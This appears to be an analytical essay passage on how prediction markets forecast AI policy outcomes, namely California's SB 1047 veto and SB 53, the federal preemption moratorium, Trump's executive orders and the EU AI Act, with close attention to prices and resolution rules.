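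News of the veto came out on September 29, apparently first in The Wall Street Journal. As it spread, one trader bought Ṁ45,192 of NO in Mowshowitz's market and left the comment "F", which gamers use to offer condolences. Another bought Ṁ1,000 of NO while doubting Newsom's explanation, which was that the bill covered only the largest models and might give people a false sense of security. (A second stored copy on Manifold confirms that both bets were in mana.)

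The price at that moment is unknown, but if it had already fallen to 5%, the larger bet would have earned at most Ṁ2,400. That may still have been worth having, since Manifold ranks its users in leagues, and one commenter was already conceding a league to a rival. Trades like these move the price the rest of the way to zero after the news has already reported the outcome.

Polymarket's rules kept its contract open until the end of September 30 in case the legislature overrode the veto. In one of the last trades, a buyer spent about $500 on 500 NO shares at 99.9 cents each to earn 50 cents.

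Dean Ball, a policy writer and prominent critic of the bill, said afterward that the veto had been obvious to anyone paying attention once Newsom mentioned a chilling effect. He called the prediction markets "low-iq throughout", perhaps for lack of trading. Mowshowitz reasonably asked why the people who found the veto obvious had not profited by betting on it. After September 17, a NO share on Polymarket cost about 80 cents, and less than two weeks later it paid a dollar. At that price, someone 95% sure of a veto would have expected a 19% return.

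Mowshowitz also used the Polymarket price to test whether SB 1047 threatened AI companies. If it did, their shares should have risen on September 17, when the bill's chances fell by 26 percentage points, and again on the Monday after the veto. He found no substantial movement on either day and concluded that investors did not expect the bill to do much harm.

The test can rule out a disaster, which is close to what some opponents had predicted, but not a moderate cost. If the law would have taken 2% off the value of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, a 26-point fall in the law's probability should have raised the shares by about 0.5%. They often move more than that in a day for no clear reason.

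### Markets left behind by the veto

Several smaller markets depended on details of the bill. Manifold's *Will California AI bill (SB-1047) be signed into law* could resolve YES only if the final law included a "kill switch", by which the creator meant that developers would have to be able to shut down even copies of a model that other people were running. One trader argued that the bill had never required this, quoting the original text, which covered only computers in the developer's "custody, control, or possession". The creator was not fully convinced but confirmed on August 23 that the market would resolve NO unless the law covered models outside the developer's control. After that, the market was almost certain to resolve NO even if Newsom signed the bill, so its price did not show how likely the bill was to become law.

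Other questions applied only if the bill became law, so the veto left their forecasts untested. On September 20, traders gave a 12% chance that, if the bill became law, two or more AI organizations would shift much of their work out of California and blame SB 1047.

Newsom's veto should also have ended markets conditional on SB 1047 passing, since that condition could no longer be met, but some creators left them open. Manifold's *If passed, will SB 1047 cover any Open Source model before 2029* was supposed to resolve N/A if he vetoed the bill. In a copy stored in January 2025, it was still open at 45%, with six traders. Manifold's *Assuming SB 1047 is passed, will the "compute threshold" of 10^26 flop* also stayed open after the veto, with 36 traders and a price of 53% in an undated copy.

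### SB 53 and a looser question

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report on how to regulate advanced AI. He chose Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had opposed SB 1047, as one of its leaders. The report nonetheless recommended much of what Newsom had vetoed, though it avoided legal liability, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the report's recommendations.

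SB 53 applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It required them to publish their safety policies and follow them, and it protected employees and contractors who reported problems. Unlike SB 1047, it did not make companies liable for catastrophes. An early draft required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement shortly before the final votes.

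Newsom's ambitions came up again, this time as a reason to sign. They were not much help in forecasting his decision, because they could explain either choice. Transformer suggested that standing up to big technology companies might raise his national profile before a run for president in 2028. It also quoted the founder of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, who said that Newsom needed the industry's money.

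Manifold's market *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* stood at 51% with ten traders on January 31, 2025, and at 47% with twelve on June 8, according to copies stored by Manifold. On September 13 it was at 52% with thirteen traders. Newsom signed SB 53, and the market resolved YES on October 4.

Ball, who had advised the White House on AI in the meantime, was more confident. In early September he told Transformer he was roughly 75% sure Newsom would sign SB 53 by the end of the month. Because Newsom had until October 15 to decide and the market covered the whole year, anyone who agreed with Ball should have put the market's probability above 75%, even without counting other bills.

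Other bills might also have counted. Under the market's first sentence, any new state law "specifically focused on AI safety or AI regulation" would count, but a list of conditions below it required the law to be primarily about AI safety, with examples such as rules for AI labs and tests of their models. In his veto message for SB 1047, Newsom wrote that he had signed over a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days. One of that year's laws, AB 2013, requires developers to publish information about their training data. A 2024 version of this market could have resolved YES under the first sentence despite the veto, but would probably have resolved NO under the list.

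Suppose traders in January 2025 thought that, if no true safety bill passed, there was a 30% chance that some other AI law would pass and count. A price of 51% then implies only a 30% chance of a true safety bill, because 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.51. That seems low for a state whose legislature had just passed one and whose governor had promised to work on another. So the loose wording probably made YES more likely than the price implied. The wording didn't affect the outcome, because SB 53 also met the stricter reading.

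The simplest explanation for a price near 50% is that hardly anyone was betting. Between the January and September copies, the market gained three traders and about Ṁ200 in bets. The related questions on the same pages were no more active. The market on whether the US or California would require licenses to train large models before 2026 was at 21% in January, June and September, although the time left had shrunk from eleven months to less than four. The market on whether California's training-data law would take effect in 2026 was at 52% on all three dates, although Newsom had already signed the law, AB 2013, which set January 1, 2026, as its starting date. Federal attempts to override state AI laws might have justified a price somewhat below 100%, but hardly one near 50%.

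The stored prices may also be older than their dates. A copy of Manifold's safety-bill market dated October 13 still shows it open at 52%, nine days after it resolved. The September figure could also predate Ball's forecast, so traders may not have ignored him.

If the price was 52% when he spoke, correcting it would have earned very little. If the pools held 1,000 shares each, slightly adjusted to give that price, a trader who agreed with Ball could have spent about Ṁ690 to push the price to 75% and received about 1,075 YES shares. The expected profit would have been about Ṁ115 for the work of following a bill through the California legislature.

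## US federal preemption, Trump's executive orders and the EU AI Act

While California was still working on SB 53, Congress considered stopping the states from enforcing AI laws at all. This overriding of state law by federal law is called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and budget bill by 215 votes to 214. MacKenzie reported in *Tax Bill Preempting State AI Laws Passes House* that one clause would bar state and local governments from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years.

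### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025, Austin Chen, a Manifold co-founder, opened the market *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* The market would resolve YES if "this provision" passed both houses and Trump signed it before the deadline. Sixty-one traders bet Ṁ120,000, and the provision changed while they were betting.

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster. A budget bill needs only a simple majority, but the Byrd rule bars provisions that are mainly about something else. One trader bought Ṁ400 of NO, arguing that the Senate would have to overrule its parliamentarian, the official who advises on such rules, and in effect end the filibuster. Senator Ted Cruz then rewrote the ban on state AI laws as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. *Proposed Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws Clears Hurdle in US Senate* (Hendrix, 2025)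 reports that the parliamentarian accepted the new version on June 21. This removed the obstacle the trader had counted on, but the trader still won the bet.

Another trader, who had just sold Ṁ1,646 of YES, asked whether the current version would count if it passed. The page shows no reply. By June 29 the provision had changed again. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* describes a deal between Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn that cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted some state laws. The deal collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Trump signed the rest of the bill on July 4.

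Chen's market resolved NO on July 16. Both stored copies date from after that and show no price from before or after the vote. According to Manifold, the market's five most successful traders made about Ṁ4,300 in total, compared with Ṁ175,000 for the top five in the main SB 1047 market.

The outcome was less certain than the 99–1 vote makes it look. Mowshowitz's *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB* quotes the technology policy analyst Neil Chilson, who said that once the provision was lost, Republican leaders arranged a near-unanimous vote to reunite their party. Chilson called the outcome "a really close win" for the moratorium's opponents. If he is right, giving the moratorium a 40% chance on June 29 was reasonable.

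### How large a penalty is a ban?

The user Bayesian ran Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025), which drew 100 traders and Ṁ47,000 in bets. Under the original rules, the market would resolve YES if the bill passed with the moratorium in it, and NO if Congress removed the moratorium or the bill failed. After Cruz rewrote the moratorium, Bayesian had to decide whether taking money away from a state amounted to a ban.

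Between June 16 and June 27, the site's software added five summaries of Bayesian's comments to the rules. Under these rules, a penalty would count as a ban only if it was so severe that no state would realistically regulate AI, not if it merely discouraged regulation. A penalty of $500 million or less per state would resolve the market NO, while $40 billion per state might resolve it YES after further investigation. If the outcome was ambiguous enough, the market would probably resolve N/A.

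These numbers don't fit the bill very well. The broadband program had $42.45 billion in total and would have received another $500 million, according to Inside Global Tech. If a state that regulated AI lost only its share of the new money, the average penalty across 50 states would have been $10 million, which is clearly a NO. If it lost its share of the whole program, the average would have been about $850 million, which falls between Bayesian's two figures. A penalty of $40 billion for every state would have required $2 trillion. (Bayesian may have taken the national total for a state's share.)

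The promise of an N/A resolution also changed what the price meant. Suppose that in late June a trader put the chances at 10% for a clear ban, 30% for an ambiguous one and 60% for none. An N/A returns everyone's mana, so only the other two cases matter to the bet, and the fair price is 10 / (10 + 60), or about 14%. Reading that price as the chance of a clear ban would overstate the chance by four points, while reading it as the chance that Congress would pass some kind of moratorium would understate it by 26.

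On July 1 Bayesian undid an earlier resolution and closed the market, with the price at 1%, while working out the final one. No surviving copy shows how it resolved. Under the original rules, the answer was probably NO because the Senate had removed the provision, and Bayesian may only have been waiting for the House to vote again.

Other sites avoided some of this trouble. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) explicitly counted a moratorium of any length, including one tied to federal funding. Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) opened on June 30, the day after the Cruz–Blackburn deal, and its five-year minimum matched the deal. Neither has a usable forecast from before the vote. The 0.1% on Metaculus dates from September. The 3% on Good Judgment Open is undated, but it had not changed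 for a month, so it probably also came after the vote.

### Trump's order against state AI laws

Supporters of preemption next tried to add it to the annual defense bill, but Congress refused again. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order instead. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*, he directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflicted with the order and to set conditions on the states' remaining broadband money. The White House was to draft a preemption law for Congress.

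The order does not itself cancel any state law, and it contains no claim that a president can do so alone. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that presidents generally lack that power.

The White House had floated a version of the order in November, and on November 19 two Manifold creators ruled on whether an executive order could count in their markets. Eric Neyman excluded orders from *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* (2025) because it asks about a law. The other market, *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation* (2025), could count executive action if it deprived states that regulate AI of more than $10 billion, but only after court challenges had concluded.

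The two questions also differ in what kind of law counts. Neyman would accept a law that preempts only some AI rules, or one that penalizes states without forbidding anything, so his market could resolve YES with nearly every state AI law still in force. He would not accept a federal AI law that overrides conflicting state laws only by implication. The other market requires a moratorium on most kinds of state regulation, including rules on liability and catastrophic risk.

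The market's $10 billion threshold is also unclear. The November ruling refers to an average across states, which seems to mean $10 billion per state. But the creator also wrote that the final version of the 2025 moratorium would have counted, which is possible only if the $10 billion is a national total and the whole broadband program was at stake.

Signing the order could not resolve Neyman's market, but it could have moved the price either way. The order called for a preemption law, which made one more likely, but it also gave supporters of preemption some of what they wanted without a law. The market was at 38% with six traders on November 24, and at 24% with thirteen traders on March 24, 2026.

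The passage of time alone could explain most of that fall. If a law was equally likely to pass on any day before the deadline, a 38% chance with 405 days left becomes 29% with 285 days left. The defeat in the defense bill, the order and everything else would then account for the other five points, and one modest bet could move a market this small by that much.

States continued to enact AI legislation, and 29 had done so in 2026 by July, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). The article suggests that the federal campaign may have limited the number.

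Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?* (2025) stood at 50% on April 19, 2026, but no one held a position in it. Its only trader had bought Ṁ20 of NO because the description gave a deadline at the end of 2026. The creator replied that the date was a mistake in AI-generated text and offered a refund, and the trader sold without a loss.

### The prediction graded "partial"

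Mowshowitz's market on the same order, Manifold's *SOAI#10*, stood much higher, at 82% with 34 traders on April 18, 2026. Its full title continues "Trump issues an unconstitutional executive order to ban state AI legislation". The title comes from a prediction in the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich and his firm, and the market resolves according to the report's own grade for that prediction.

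Mowshowitz's title leaves out a condition in the original prediction, which was for an order "that is found unconstitutional by SCOTUS" (the Supreme Court), as quoted in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). A summary in Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) shortened it further, to "Trump bans state AI laws". Someone who read only the title could think that the order had nearly settled the matter, but the original prediction also required the Supreme Court to strike down the order within ten months of its signing, which is very fast for a constitutional case.

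The traders who explained their bets were mostly forecasting how the authors would grade the prediction. An automated account that bought YES at 81% conceded that the order's constitutionality was debatable but thought the authors would count the prediction as fulfilled. A second commenter argued that the order was in practice an unconstitutional ban, and that people who had worded the prediction this way would probably agree.

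State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*, published before the grading, set a stricter standard than these traders expected. It said that a clean hit required a Supreme Court ruling, that lower-court injunctions would support a "partial", and that if the cases never reached the Supreme Court in time, "the miss is ours". It also noted that the order relies on lawsuits against state laws and does not ban them.

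*The State of AI Report 2026*, which Benaich published on October 8, gave a grade of "partial". That was arguably generous by the standard in its own essay, since the report had found no Supreme Court ruling against the order.

Mowshowitz's rules allow only YES or NO and don't say how to resolve a "partial" grade. Their fallback, asking Anthropic's best model to judge the exact wording, applies only if the authors give no grade by the end of 2026, and they gave one. The need for a rule on partial grades was foreseeable, because State of AI Report (2026) shows that two of the authors' six earlier policy predictions were graded "partial", which they define as directionally right but failing a specific condition.

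NO looks like the better resolution, because the exact wording was not met and the strict hit rate leaves out partially correct predictions. If Mowshowitz agrees, the 82% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.67. A trader who expected an order against state AI laws was still right about the main event. No copy from after the grading has been found.

### An order on new models

The next big order, in June 2026, concerned the government's access to new AI models. It would seem to be covered by Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, which mirrors a Metaculus question. The question resolves YES if a law or executive order in 2026 introduces at least one new safety requirement for private AI developers, based on a model's general capabilities rather than a particular use.

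A duplicate of the question stood at 37% on January 8, with only three traders, according to Manifold. In early May the White House announced that it was studying an order to vet new models before release. An automated account then reported that the price in the main market had jumped 12.4 points, to about 31%. The account switched from NO to YES because one of Google's Gemini models had given it an estimate of 45%. It explained that mandatory vetting would meet the criteria. By May 9 the price was 26%, with 34 traders.

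But the June order asked for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026). A voluntary framework is hard to call a requirement. The export controls that made Anthropic withdraw two models the same month were compulsory, but the government imposed them under existing powers, and the question requires a new law or order. On a literal reading, neither the June order nor the export controls count. Traders who bought YES in May because they foresaw an order on unreleased models may end up like those who foresaw Biden's 2023 order in Barnett's market.

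In Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US*, an executive order counts only if the opposing party later takes the White House and leaves the order in place for 100 days, so no Trump order could count before 2029.

| Market | Does an executive order count? | Traders | Last stored price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman, preemption by January 3, 2027 | No | 13 | 24% (March 24, 2026) |
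| Moratorium on nearly all state AI rules before 2030 | Yes, if it costs states over $10 billion and survives in court | 5 | 34% (December 16, 2025) |
| Mowshowitz, unconstitutional order | Yes, depending on the authors' grade | 34 | 82% (April 18, 2026) |
| Preemption of SB 53 by November 2028 | No | 1 | 50% (April 19, 2026) |
| Mirrored question, safety requirement in 2026 | Yes, if it imposes a requirement | 34 | 26% (May 9, 2026) |
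| National safety law | Yes, if it outlasts a change of party | Not shown | Not shown |

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act dates from June 13, 2024, and applies in stages. Its first prohibitions took effect on February 2, 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, on August 2, 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. A saved page from before January 2025 lists a Manifold market with a 20% chance that all member states would implement the Act before the end of 2024. The timetable had already ruled this out, unless "implement" meant only that the Act was in force.

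The EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. The technical standards that companies needed were not ready, so in November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a delay. By June 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their supervisory authorities. The delay became law in July 2026 and moved many of those rules to December 2, 2027, as Forkast reported.

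I found no Manifold market on the delay to the EU AI Act. The State of AI Report predicted in 2024 that the Act's early implementation would be softer than expected, and rated its prediction "partial" the following autumn. The European Commission proposed the delay a few weeks later.

In a much smaller Manifold market, *Will the EU announce the creation of a new agency*, traders bet on whether the EU would announce, before 2025, a new agency to oversee the AI Act. The outcome depended on what counted as an agency. The creator mentioned a think tank's proposal for an agency with its own staff and legal personhood, but the EU set up the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and has no separate legal personality. One trader doubted that the EU would create an agency at all, since it has few of them and the draft law left enforcement to the member states. The trader then asked whether a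 new body in a single member state would count, but got no answer.

The market stood at 32% in a copy that Manifold stored while betting was still open. The same page links to a market on who would lead the AI Office, so the office already existed. The 32% could therefore have been a reasonable estimate of the chance that an office would count as an agency. It could also have been out of line because few people were paying attention to the market, since five traders had bet Ṁ75 in total.

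Manifold's staff managed the question, and it resolved YES on January 6, 2025. That answer is defensible in ordinary English, but it would have been NO under the definition in the think tank's proposal. The most successful trader made Ṁ12.

Companies that make general-purpose models can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Manifold's *When will the third draft of the EU AI Act Codes*, which had three traders, was the easiest market on the code to settle. The Commission published the draft on March 11, 2025, and a trader posted the link, but the market did not resolve until May 14.

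The same page lists a 35% chance that one of the original signers would violate the code by the end of 2027, and a 78% chance that the EU would fine a company that did. Outsiders will mostly learn of violations through Commission announcements, and the cases it announces are the most likely to end in a fine, which may explain why the second figure looks high for a voluntary code.

Manifold's question *Will the US Government issue a statement criticising the Code of Practice* had 29 traders and was at 69% in a copy that probably dates from 2025. It was at 67% in October 2025. The title requires a statement, but according to the description the question "is intended to catch many possible ways" the US might try to block the code. Private pressure on American companies would fit the description but not the title. The result is unknown.

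On May 9, 2026, eleven traders on Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* put a 63% chance on enforcement against a leading lab during 2026. A fine would count, and so would a formal investigation or a formal request for information, even if nothing came of it. A 63% chance of a fine would seem absurdly high, since the law's rules on such labs' models were less than a year old, but the figure is less surprising given that a request for documents would be enough.

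The authorities must also announce the action publicly, so a request kept confidential would not count. When a trader asked about Chinese companies, the creator replied that any developer qualifies if the AI Office classifies its model as posing systemic risk. The creator thought this covered Alibaba and DeepSeek, so a formal letter to either could settle the market even if no American or European lab received one.
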